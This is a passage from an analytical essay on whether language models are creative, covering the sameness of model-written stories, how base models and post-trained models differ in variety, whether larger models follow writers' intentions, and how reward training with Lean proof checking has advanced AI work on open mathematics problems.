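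The convergence is real but smaller than the raw similarity scores suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to one request share a topic, a length and a tone, which raises their similarity even when the ideas differ. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of all pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety.

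Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues found that models' metaphors about time formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90 per cent and weaving in only 3 per cent, along with many rarer comparisons. This corrects the description, but answers dominated by one idea are hardly more varied than answers dominated by two. A better objection is that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study has human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

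In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) compare models' writing with human writing. They gave bare requests such as "Write a story" to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51 per cent, and a character called Elias in 26.5 per cent. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels. An editor's request for a crime story about a widow is much more detailed than "Write a story", but Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex requests.

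### What the objective predicts

The German technology site heise reports in *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* that Wenger suspects models converge because they all learn from roughly the same material. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgements, also points to similar next-token objectives and overlapping post-training. It argues that objectives that reward capturing statistical regularities may push models towards a small set of very probable answers.

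That argument conflicts with how the loss works. As the widow example showed, next-token training penalises a model for exaggerating how common the usual choice is. If two models predicted the same text perfectly, the two models' probabilities would be identical for every continuation, but their stories would still differ because each story would be a separate sample from the whole range of human writing. If one human author in twenty has the widow eat her letter, each model would do the same in about one story in twenty.

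The same reasoning applies to the name Elias, which occurs 4 times per million words in the fiction that the Allen Institute for AI used to pretrain Olmo 3. A model that predicted that fiction accurately would use the name about as rarely. A model that used it 600 times as often would predict the fiction worse. This comparison is rough, because real models are not perfect predictors and few published novels follow the words "Write a story".

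### Base models against their post-trained versions

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta produced one of the four, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu, an openly published recipe that uses supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

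In the simplest test, each model chose a random whole number from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 1,500 choices. The base models' choices were spread much more evenly than those of the post-trained versions, which chose 7 far too often. But 7 was also the base models' most common choice, and it is many people's favourite. Later training seems to have strengthened a bias that the base models already had, probably from human text.

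The models then played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and countered their most likely move. A predictable player does badly in both games. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
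| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, about half of the drop from the base model to the full recipe had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. That stage uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of example answers instead of a vast mixture of documents, so a change of objective can't explain this part of the drop. Next-token training can therefore produce narrow behaviour when its examples are narrow, which means the objective and later training aren't fully separate explanations.

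West and Potts also had Llama-Instruct, the full Tulu model and the 70-billion-parameter base model write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, and the researchers used these comparisons to pick a winner from the 15 poems on each topic. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but the preferred poem on only one and the most pleasant on none. One of its coffee poems began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of Tulu's began "Rich aroma fills the air".

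This is the most direct evidence on the cause of sameness, but it comes from one family of base models and a small poetry contest. The number and game tests measure unpredictability, which is only loosely related to creative intent. The crime writer doesn't choose at random when she has her widow eat the letter. The researchers also kept only poems with the right number of lines, so the results don't show how often each model failed to write what they had asked for.

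### How later training could narrow the range

One of Hamilton and Mimno's four models belongs to the Olmo 3 family. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for that family, so they could search it for the lighthouses. The table shows how often three of the recurring words occur per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
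|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0 per cent of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent of those used for preference training, and 10.9 per cent of those used for reinforcement learning. This points towards the later stages, but even 10.9 per cent is far below 88.3 per cent. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain their dominance. They speculate that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many of the post-training stories, and write whatever is safe instead.

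The count for preference data included only the answer the judge preferred in each pair. Preference training responds to the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so if the name Elias appears just as often in the rejected ones, the data wouldn't train a model to favour it. Counting both would be an easy test, and retraining a model without the roughly 3,000 stories that contain the words would be a better one.

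Human novelists hardly ever use the name Elara, so models probably wrote many of the post-training stories in which it appears. Jiang and colleagues list contamination from model-written text as one possible reason different companies' models agree. A quirk of one model could spread this way to other developers' models.

Preference training can also make a rare kind of answer dominant. With the usual penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, the optimal result is to multiply each answer's probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the probabilities so they sum to 1. If lighthouse stories start as 3 per cent of a model's output and score 5.5β higher than all other stories, they end up as 88 per cent.

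A general taste for familiar text would narrow everything at once. The researchers who proposed verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025, blame a bias of this kind among the people who rate answers. Suppose that raters add a bonus of b times the logarithm of an answer's original probability. Then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + b/β) × e^(quality/β)

When the answers are equally good, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If b equals β, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. The ending in which the widow eats her letter drops from 5 per cent of stories to 0.6 per cent, even if nobody thinks it makes a worse story.

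West and Potts provide a little evidence about raters. In their contests, people tended to prefer the poems rated pleasant (a rank correlation of 0.34), but preference had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). These raters seem indifferent to originality. Training on their choices would still push a model away from original poems whenever those poems were less pleasant.

Variety could disappear even with unbiased raters. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The two agreed much less on answers that people rated about equally. Some drop is inevitable because small differences are hard to rank. But if a reward model arbitrarily scores one of two equally good stories 3β higher, training makes that story about 20 times as likely relative to the other.

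### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest fix to try is a different prompt. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models' suggested uses for objects rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people's. Even a prompt that demanded bland, generic answers raised it, to 0.492.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective ones, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, cut the share of the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers in which a labelling model could identify an idea. However, the share of answers with no identifiable idea rose from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and nobody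 rated the quality, so some of the extra variety may just be more obscure writing.

Asking for several answers at once looks more promising. Some models in the same study answered a request for one metaphor about time with a list of several. Of the 37 comparisons the models made, 26 appeared only in these lists. When a model gave only one metaphor, it chose a river 85 per cent of the time. The models could evidently produce other metaphors but rarely picked them. Verbalized sampling draws out these less common answers by asking for a list with a probability for each.

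The random-number test gives the idea some further support. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one answer, the post-trained models spread their choices far more evenly, although they repeated numbers less often than random draws would. Avoiding repeats is a flaw in random numbers, but it would help an editor who wants ten different crime stories. Neither experiment shows whether the tenth answer on a list is as good as the first.

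Developers can also reward novelty during preference training. Ismayilzada and colleagues did this in 2025 with Creative Preference Optimization, which made the output more novel and varied but often somewhat worse in quality.

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed models without further training. Their method ranks a network's weights by how much they contribute when the model processes prompts such as "Surprise me". It then strengthens the weights that rank highly for these prompts but not for prompts such as "Be precise". The researchers applied it to six post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and recruited 720 people to rate answers. Originality ratings rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations for uses of objects and 0.40 for invented game-show challenges. One steered model suggested turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out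 its pages and gluing in strips of wood.

Steering made the models' answers less useful. Originality and usefulness already had a correlation of −0.49 before steering, and steering mostly traded usefulness for originality. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness rose 15 per cent, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size (p = 0.18). The steered models also scored about 3 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge. They remained repetitive, as the similarity between a model's own answers fell by only 2.4 per cent for uses and 5.5 per cent for challenges.

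No study has yet shown that any of these methods restores variety without lowering quality. But the correlation between originality and usefulness is only −0.49, which means originality explains about a quarter of the variation in usefulness, so many answers can score well on both.

### What follows for the two sides

If the next-token objective were the main cause of sameness, base models should be about as uniform as their post-trained versions. In West and Potts's study, base models were much less predictable in games, and their best poems were more original. The recurring lighthouses in model writing are therefore weak evidence that next-token prediction causes the sameness.

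These results don't help the scaling argument much either. More parameters and more text may give a base model a wider range of ideas, but the same post-training could narrow the range again. It is also unclear whether larger base models are more varied to begin with. The 70-billion-parameter base model's single numbers were less evenly spread than the 8-billion model's, though it was less predictable in both games.

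A sceptic can reply that base models are varied partly because they are less coherent. If a widow in a story eats her letter, that adds to a measure of variety whether she is destroying evidence or the model has lost track of the plot. The poetry contest gives this some support, since the base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. Repeating the molecule study with stories from base and post-trained models could settle the matter if readers picked out the good stories before anyone counted how many different ones remained.

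Current models may well get variety without coherence from pretraining, then lose the variety when post-training makes them coherent, as a sceptic could argue. But training doesn't have to have this effect. When an answer can only pass or fail, the ideal result that Huang and colleagues derived removes the failures and keeps the successful answers in their original proportions. A judge that rejected incoherent stories and scored all the good ones equally would therefore leave the eaten letter as likely as before, relative to other good openings. Current reward models are far from scoring stories this way.

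The lighthouse stories also complicate the test for a purpose of one's own. Models that write thousands of them arguably keep returning to a subject nobody assigned. But if they write them because training rewarded such stories, they fail the test, because they haven't passed up an easier reward.

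## Whether larger models carry out a person's creative intention better

Most people who ask a language model for a story want a certain kind of story and judge the model by whether they get it, not by whether the model has a purpose of its own. A model can disappoint them because it can't do what they asked, or because it fills in what they left out in a way they would never have chosen. Scale could plausibly make a model more capable, but it is less clear how it could supply what the user left out.

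### What ten words leave open

Suppose the crime writer is in a hurry and types "Write a short, dark, funny crime story about a widow." She knows the story she wants, but those ten words fit many others.

| Decision | What she has in mind | What would fit the request just as well |
|---|---|---|
| Who killed the husband | The widow | His business partner |
| When readers find out | On the last page | In the opening sentence |
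| Who tells the story | A neighbour who adores her | The widow |
| Where the comedy comes from | Her good spirits at the wrong moments | A hopeless policeman |
| What readers should feel at the end | Fondness, then horror | Relief that she got away |
| What happens to the letter | She eats it | There is no letter |

Writing involves choices down to each word, which is why Chiang thinks a short prompt leaves most of the art to the program.

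Suppose a writer asks for a story in ten words, leaving open twelve decisions that she cares about. If a model guesses each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all twelve right in 7 per cent of its stories. At 90 per cent, the figure rises to 28 per cent. Small improvements in guessing therefore matter a lot, which favours scaling. But the request limits how well anyone can guess. A human ghostwriter with the same ten words would also get some of the decisions wrong, and would probably ask her about them. Gallotta and colleagues want models to ask about ambiguous requests too, before they write anything.

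She may not have settled all twelve, as is often the case with vague briefs. No amount of training can help a model guess a preference she hasn't formed, though several quick drafts might help her form it.

### Following a request and being able to fulfil it

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that making language models bigger doesn't in itself make them better at following a user's intent. They trained versions of GPT-3 on human rankings of answers and called the results InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model with no training in answering requests.

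The comparison covered a broad mix of requests, not specifically creative work, and it doesn't show that size is useless. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when told to. The table gives the success rates.

| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
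| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

An InstructGPT model about the same size as the one raters had preferred to the full GPT-3 almost always failed this simple editing task. Preference training made models try to fulfil requests, but on this task only greater size made them much better at doing so. A crime writer who asks for every mention of the policeman to be removed needs a large model that has also had preference training.

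Developers now post-train nearly all their chat models, so it is more useful to compare post-trained models of different sizes. Among these, larger models seem better at carrying out what the user has spelled out, as the tests by Tan and colleagues and by Nakajima and colleagues suggested. But those tests can't show whether larger models are better at guessing what the user has left unsaid, such as that the widow is the culprit.

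### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 is the closest thing to a public experiment on how pretraining scale affects responses to creative requests. Fortune (2025) reported that it would be the company's last model built by the old method of making each version bigger and training it on more data. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, as saying that the model had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 didn't reason before it answered, so long chains of reasoning can't explain its results.

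OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) claimed that the model followed users' intent better and had "stronger aesthetic intuition and creativity". Human testers preferred it to GPT-4o on between 56.8 and 63.2 per cent of queries, depending on the kind of query, but it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use.

Karpathy found everything "a little bit better" with GPT-4.5, though in ways that were hard to point to. He then ran a public test, described in a post quoted in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*. He showed people pairs of answers, asked them to vote for the better one, and promised to reveal after eight hours which model had written which. Voters preferred GPT-4 in four of the five rounds. The only percentages come from a cryptocurrency news page, Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5*, which says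 GPT-4.5 received 56, 43 and 35 per cent of the votes in the first three rounds.

With only five rounds, the older model would have won at least four about 19 per cent of the time even if each had been a coin toss. Karpathy worried that informal checks like this suffer from small samples and confirmation bias. The voters also hadn't written the requests, so they could say which answer they liked but not which was closer to what the requester had wanted.

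Some admirers of GPT-4.5 replied that the voters had poor taste. This may be true, but if every vote against the larger model is put down to bad taste, no poll could count against it. In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the model did have better taste, yet he sided with the public on all but one pair and called the outcome "a super disappointing result". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post found the paired answers strikingly alike and bad in the same ways, with unfunny stand-up and poems that didn't scan. The commenter added that nobody had needed to appeal to taste to see the new abilities of GPT-3 or GPT-4. Another replied that as models get better at predicting text, readers need more skill to notice the gains. Both could be right, in which case further scaling might please a few expert readers and leave most users indifferent.

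It is also unclear how much larger GPT-4.5 was than the older model in the poll. Willison names that model as GPT-4o, while Mowshowitz and Blockchain News call it GPT-4. One LessWrong commenter guessed that models like GPT-4o already used several times the compute of the original GPT-4, which would mean GPT-4.5 used only three or four times as much compute as they did.

Even a comparison with the right model wouldn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI had also changed the architecture and scaled up post-training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, new techniques that used data from smaller models improved GPT-4.5's "steerability, understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". Those qualities matter most for following somebody's intention. So if GPT-4.5 did serve writers better, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its size.

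Some early users also found that GPT-4.5 wrote better than it planned. Mowshowitz relays Eleanor Konik's report that it did poorly at outlining a fifty-chapter book, while o1-pro, a reasoning model, did well. He suggested having a reasoning model write the outline and GPT-4.5 write the prose. Konik's report is one user's experience, but it fits the idea that a larger pretraining run doesn't improve every part of creative work equally.

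Comparisons with later flagship models don't isolate the effect of pretraining scale either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* explains that developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for reasoning models made post-training worth scaling, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods could replace roughly nine tenths of a model's pretraining compute at the same performance. A writer who finds that a model from 2026 understands her better than GPT-4 did has therefore learned little about the effect of pretraining scale.

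### Models trained on one author

A different experiment kept the model's size fixed and changed its training data. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers who held or were taking a Master of Fine Arts degree (MFA), from leading American creative writing programmes including the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Each received $75 for a passage of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, with no time limit. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed description of what to write, based on a passage by that author.

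In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They then trained that author's copy to reproduce each passage from its description. They excluded the passages the test was based on from this training.

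The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. They saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without being told which was which. For quality, they chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the famous author's original and chose the passage that was closer to it. Each result is an odds ratio comparing the odds that a judge picked the model's passage with the odds that the judge picked the human's, so a figure above 1 favours the models. Odds ratios make preferences look larger than percentages do, so the last column gives the approximate share of choices that went to the models, calculated from the odds ratios for the prompted models.

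| Models and judges | Question | Odds ratio | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, expert judges | Style | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted, expert judges | Quality | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted, general readers | Style | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, general readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, expert judges | Style | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned, expert judges | Quality | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | Style | 16.65 | 80% |
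| Fine-tuned, general readers | Quality | 5.42 | 70% |

The experts went from strongly preferring the human passages to preferring the models' on both questions. General readers had already liked the prompted models' prose, but they hardly agreed about individual pairs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on the quality of those passages, compared with 0.41 for the experts.

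*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 general readers. It reports that experts preferred human writing to that of prompted models in 82.7 per cent of cases, but preferred AI writing in 62 per cent of cases once the models were fine-tuned. In interviews, expert writers who had preferred the AI passages described losing confidence in their own taste.

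The method was supervised fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, with mostly default settings. Supervised fine-tuning ordinarily uses the next-token loss, although outsiders can't inspect what OpenAI's service computes. If it uses that loss, the experts' judgement reversed after next-token training on a few well-chosen books, without a new objective or a larger model. Earlier next-token training on a vast mixture of text, followed by preference training, had not produced this result.

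Across the 30 authors, the researchers found almost no link between the amount of an author's text and readers' preferences, even though they had two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. The comparison is imperfect because they trained the models for Murakami and three other authors with many or long books on one pass through the text, and the rest on three. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model needs huge amounts of an author's work to imitate their style.

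This result is strong evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can't produce prose that experts admire. It doesn't show that next-token prediction is enough by itself, since GPT-4o had been through preference training before the researchers fine-tuned it. GPT-4o also corrected the fine-tuned models' grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips, and the researchers generated a new passage when one left out required content or copied the original. The fine-tuned condition included only 30 finished passages, one per author.

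The researchers say that fine-tuning worked because it removed the models' stylistic quirks. A detection program flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI writing and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. But clichés and two other measured features explained only about a quarter of the link between a passage being detectable and expert judges disliking it, so much of what the experts disliked in the prompted passages remains unidentified.

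### What the result leaves open about intent

Judges of quality saw only the two passages, so they could judge the writing but not how well it matched the user's intention. The votes on style come closer to measuring that match, because judges could compare each passage with an original it was meant to resemble. On style, the fine-tuned models clearly beat trained writers.

But the instructions already contained most of the storytelling decisions. The researchers print a description of a passage by Annie Ernaux about the Sunday when her father tried to kill her mother. The description is well over a hundred words long, names the narrator, and gives the order of events and the ending. Ernaux had already decided what happens, so a model working from it only has to choose the sentences. Someone who described the widow, the neighbour, the letter and the last page in the same detail might get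 a good passage from a fine-tuned model, because she would have done the plotting herself.

Other research suggests that models remain easiest to tell from people by their plotting. *StoryScope* (2026) represents stories by their narrative features, such as how the plot unfolds, and leaves out wording. Stories by five AI models formed a tight cluster well apart from human ones. A classifier could still separate the two groups after stylistic edits, scoring 93.9 per cent on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Fine-tuning on an author's work might therefore hide a model's habits of phrasing but leave its narrative habits in place. Chakrabarty and colleagues couldn't have detected those narrative habits, because the human authors' own passages supplied the events.

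A direct test would give the fine-tuned models the ten-word request instead. If a model trained on Atwood's books chose narrators and endings that her readers found characteristic, it would have learned more than how she writes sentences. Even then, a user might want something that Atwood would never write.

Length is another limit. Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that current models can't by themselves keep plot, theme and quality in balance over thousands of words. They say it is "merely a matter of time" before models can, but their experiment offers no evidence on this, since a 450-word passage hardly needs an overall plan.

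### Readers and recognisable habits in 2026

In March 2026, the New York Times ran a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54 per cent preferred the AI passages. With so many readers, chance can't explain the majority, but it is close to an even split and depends on which passages the newspaper picked. Like the general readers in the fine-tuning experiment, these readers chose the prose they liked rather than checking it against a request of their own.

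Newer models also keep habits that users didn't request. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 could tell from a single text, without a list of candidates, whether an AI wrote it and which company made that AI. It could often identify human writers too. It had more trouble identifying open-weight models and lesser-known authors. When frontier models explained their guesses, they associated Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. A user who doesn't specify a style therefore tends to get the developer's usual one, and probably the sameness that preference training encourages.

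The same finding gives some support to the scaling argument. A model that can name a writer from one sample has learned a lot about how that writer differs from everyone else. As with an author's intentions, this knowledge doesn't guarantee that the model will use it when asked to write. The prompted models in the earlier experiment were given 20 samples and still failed to convince the experts, but those models date from 2024. Repeating the prompted condition with models from 2026 would show whether newer ones still need fine-tuning to write in a requested voice.

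### Writers at work with models

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found fiction generation in more than a third of the conversations it studied, including original stories, roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. Many people who generate fiction are readers making something for themselves. They may have decided very little in advance, and if they enjoy the result, there may be no unmet intention to measure. A novelist with a half-finished book is in a harder position, because a new chapter has to fit the decisions she has already made.

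Most of the evidence on how such work goes wrong concerns the process. Gallotta and colleagues warn that designers may notice a model's misreading only late. They cite a study by Khurana and colleagues (2025) in which users strongly preferred systems that left them explicit control, especially for exploratory creative work. They also describe FlexMind, which lets users ask about each idea's weaknesses and turn the answers into requests for changes. Its users rated the resulting ideas as better and deeper. These results suggest that a better way of correcting the model may help a writer as much as a better model would.

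Larger and newer models meet more of the requirements that people state. The evidence on unstated requirements consists mainly of OpenAI's claims about GPT-4.5 and a handful of votes. None of the research follows the same writers from an older model to a newer one, so it can't show whether newer models follow writers' intentions more closely.

A study that did compare model generations would need to record writers' aims before the first draft, because those aims may shift towards the model's suggestions. If the crime writer starts with a widow who eats a letter and ends up happy with one who reads it, her satisfaction is no evidence that the model carried out her intention. Gallotta and colleagues cite a related finding by Kumar and colleagues (2025) that people who had used a language model were less original afterwards, even when they worked without it.

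## Why reward training has advanced mathematics faster than literature, and what forecasters expect

Developers now spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the leading models no longer improve through next-token training alone. The new training achieves more when someone can check answers easily and reliably, as mathematicians can with proofs but nobody can with stories.

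### What a checker makes possible

Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right 20 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in ten million attempts, which is too rare for it to learn from its successes. But it solves two-step problems once in 25 attempts, and reinforcement learning can make those successful steps more likely. If practice on short problems raises the success rate to 70 per cent per step, the model completes the ten-step proof about once in 35 attempts, often enough to learn from those successes too. Longer reasoning also helps, because the model can abandon a bad step and try another before answering.

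Reward training only works if the check is reliable. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests each proof against basic axioms of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A proof can pass even if it includes a step that no mathematician would have thought of. Next-token training would teach a model that such a step is improbable, whereas rewarding proofs that pass in Lean makes the model more likely to use the steps in them.

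### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained on checkable tasks. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when both had hundreds of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Much of the apparent new ability may therefore have already been in the base model, and training seems to have removed some rare approaches that worked.

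Researchers at Nvidia soon reported a different result. They trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts they gave it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. In the ten-step example, the base model could already take every step, so a sceptic can say that training only sharpened it. But before training, the proof turned up once in ten million attempts, which is too rare to be useful, and afterwards it turned up regularly. In fiction, if one in a thousand of a base model's crime stories is excellent, sharpening that made such stories common would close much of the gap in quality without adding any ability.

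### Mathematics in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the most transparent test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he thought were difficult and important. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

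Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Most of the remaining problems had two to five attempts each, all unsuccessful, which is too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent. The Lean requirement also made the test harder. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

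The low score was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, covering 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant.

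Most of these results are still only claims. About 42 per cent of the main ones came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

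Even when a proof passes Lean, it may be that nobody understands it. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in theoretical computer science, that came with a Lean certificate. The day after the release, he thought that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone. A Lean certificate may also not match the written argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

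The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

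Outsiders can't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed to these results. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and it hasn't named the model behind the October manuscripts. The results do show that systems that began with next-token prediction can go on to solve problems that the people whose text they learned from had failed to solve. This is evidence against the view that next-token pretraining permanently limits what a model can discover, but not against the narrower claim that pretraining alone wouldn't have been enough.

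### Which of Boden's kinds these results could show

Some of the results look like combinational creativity. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI later proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework for describing three of the fundamental forces, is mathematically sound, building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model's proof required persistence and skill more than a new kind of idea.

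Astra's disproof of problem 74 fits exploratory creativity, since a counterexample is something unnoticed within accepted rules. Transformation is the hard case, and Franceschelli and Musolesi think current agents can't achieve it. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, as quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In Boden's terms, a new connection would be a combination, and a new type of mathematics might be a transformation. The proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say which it contains.

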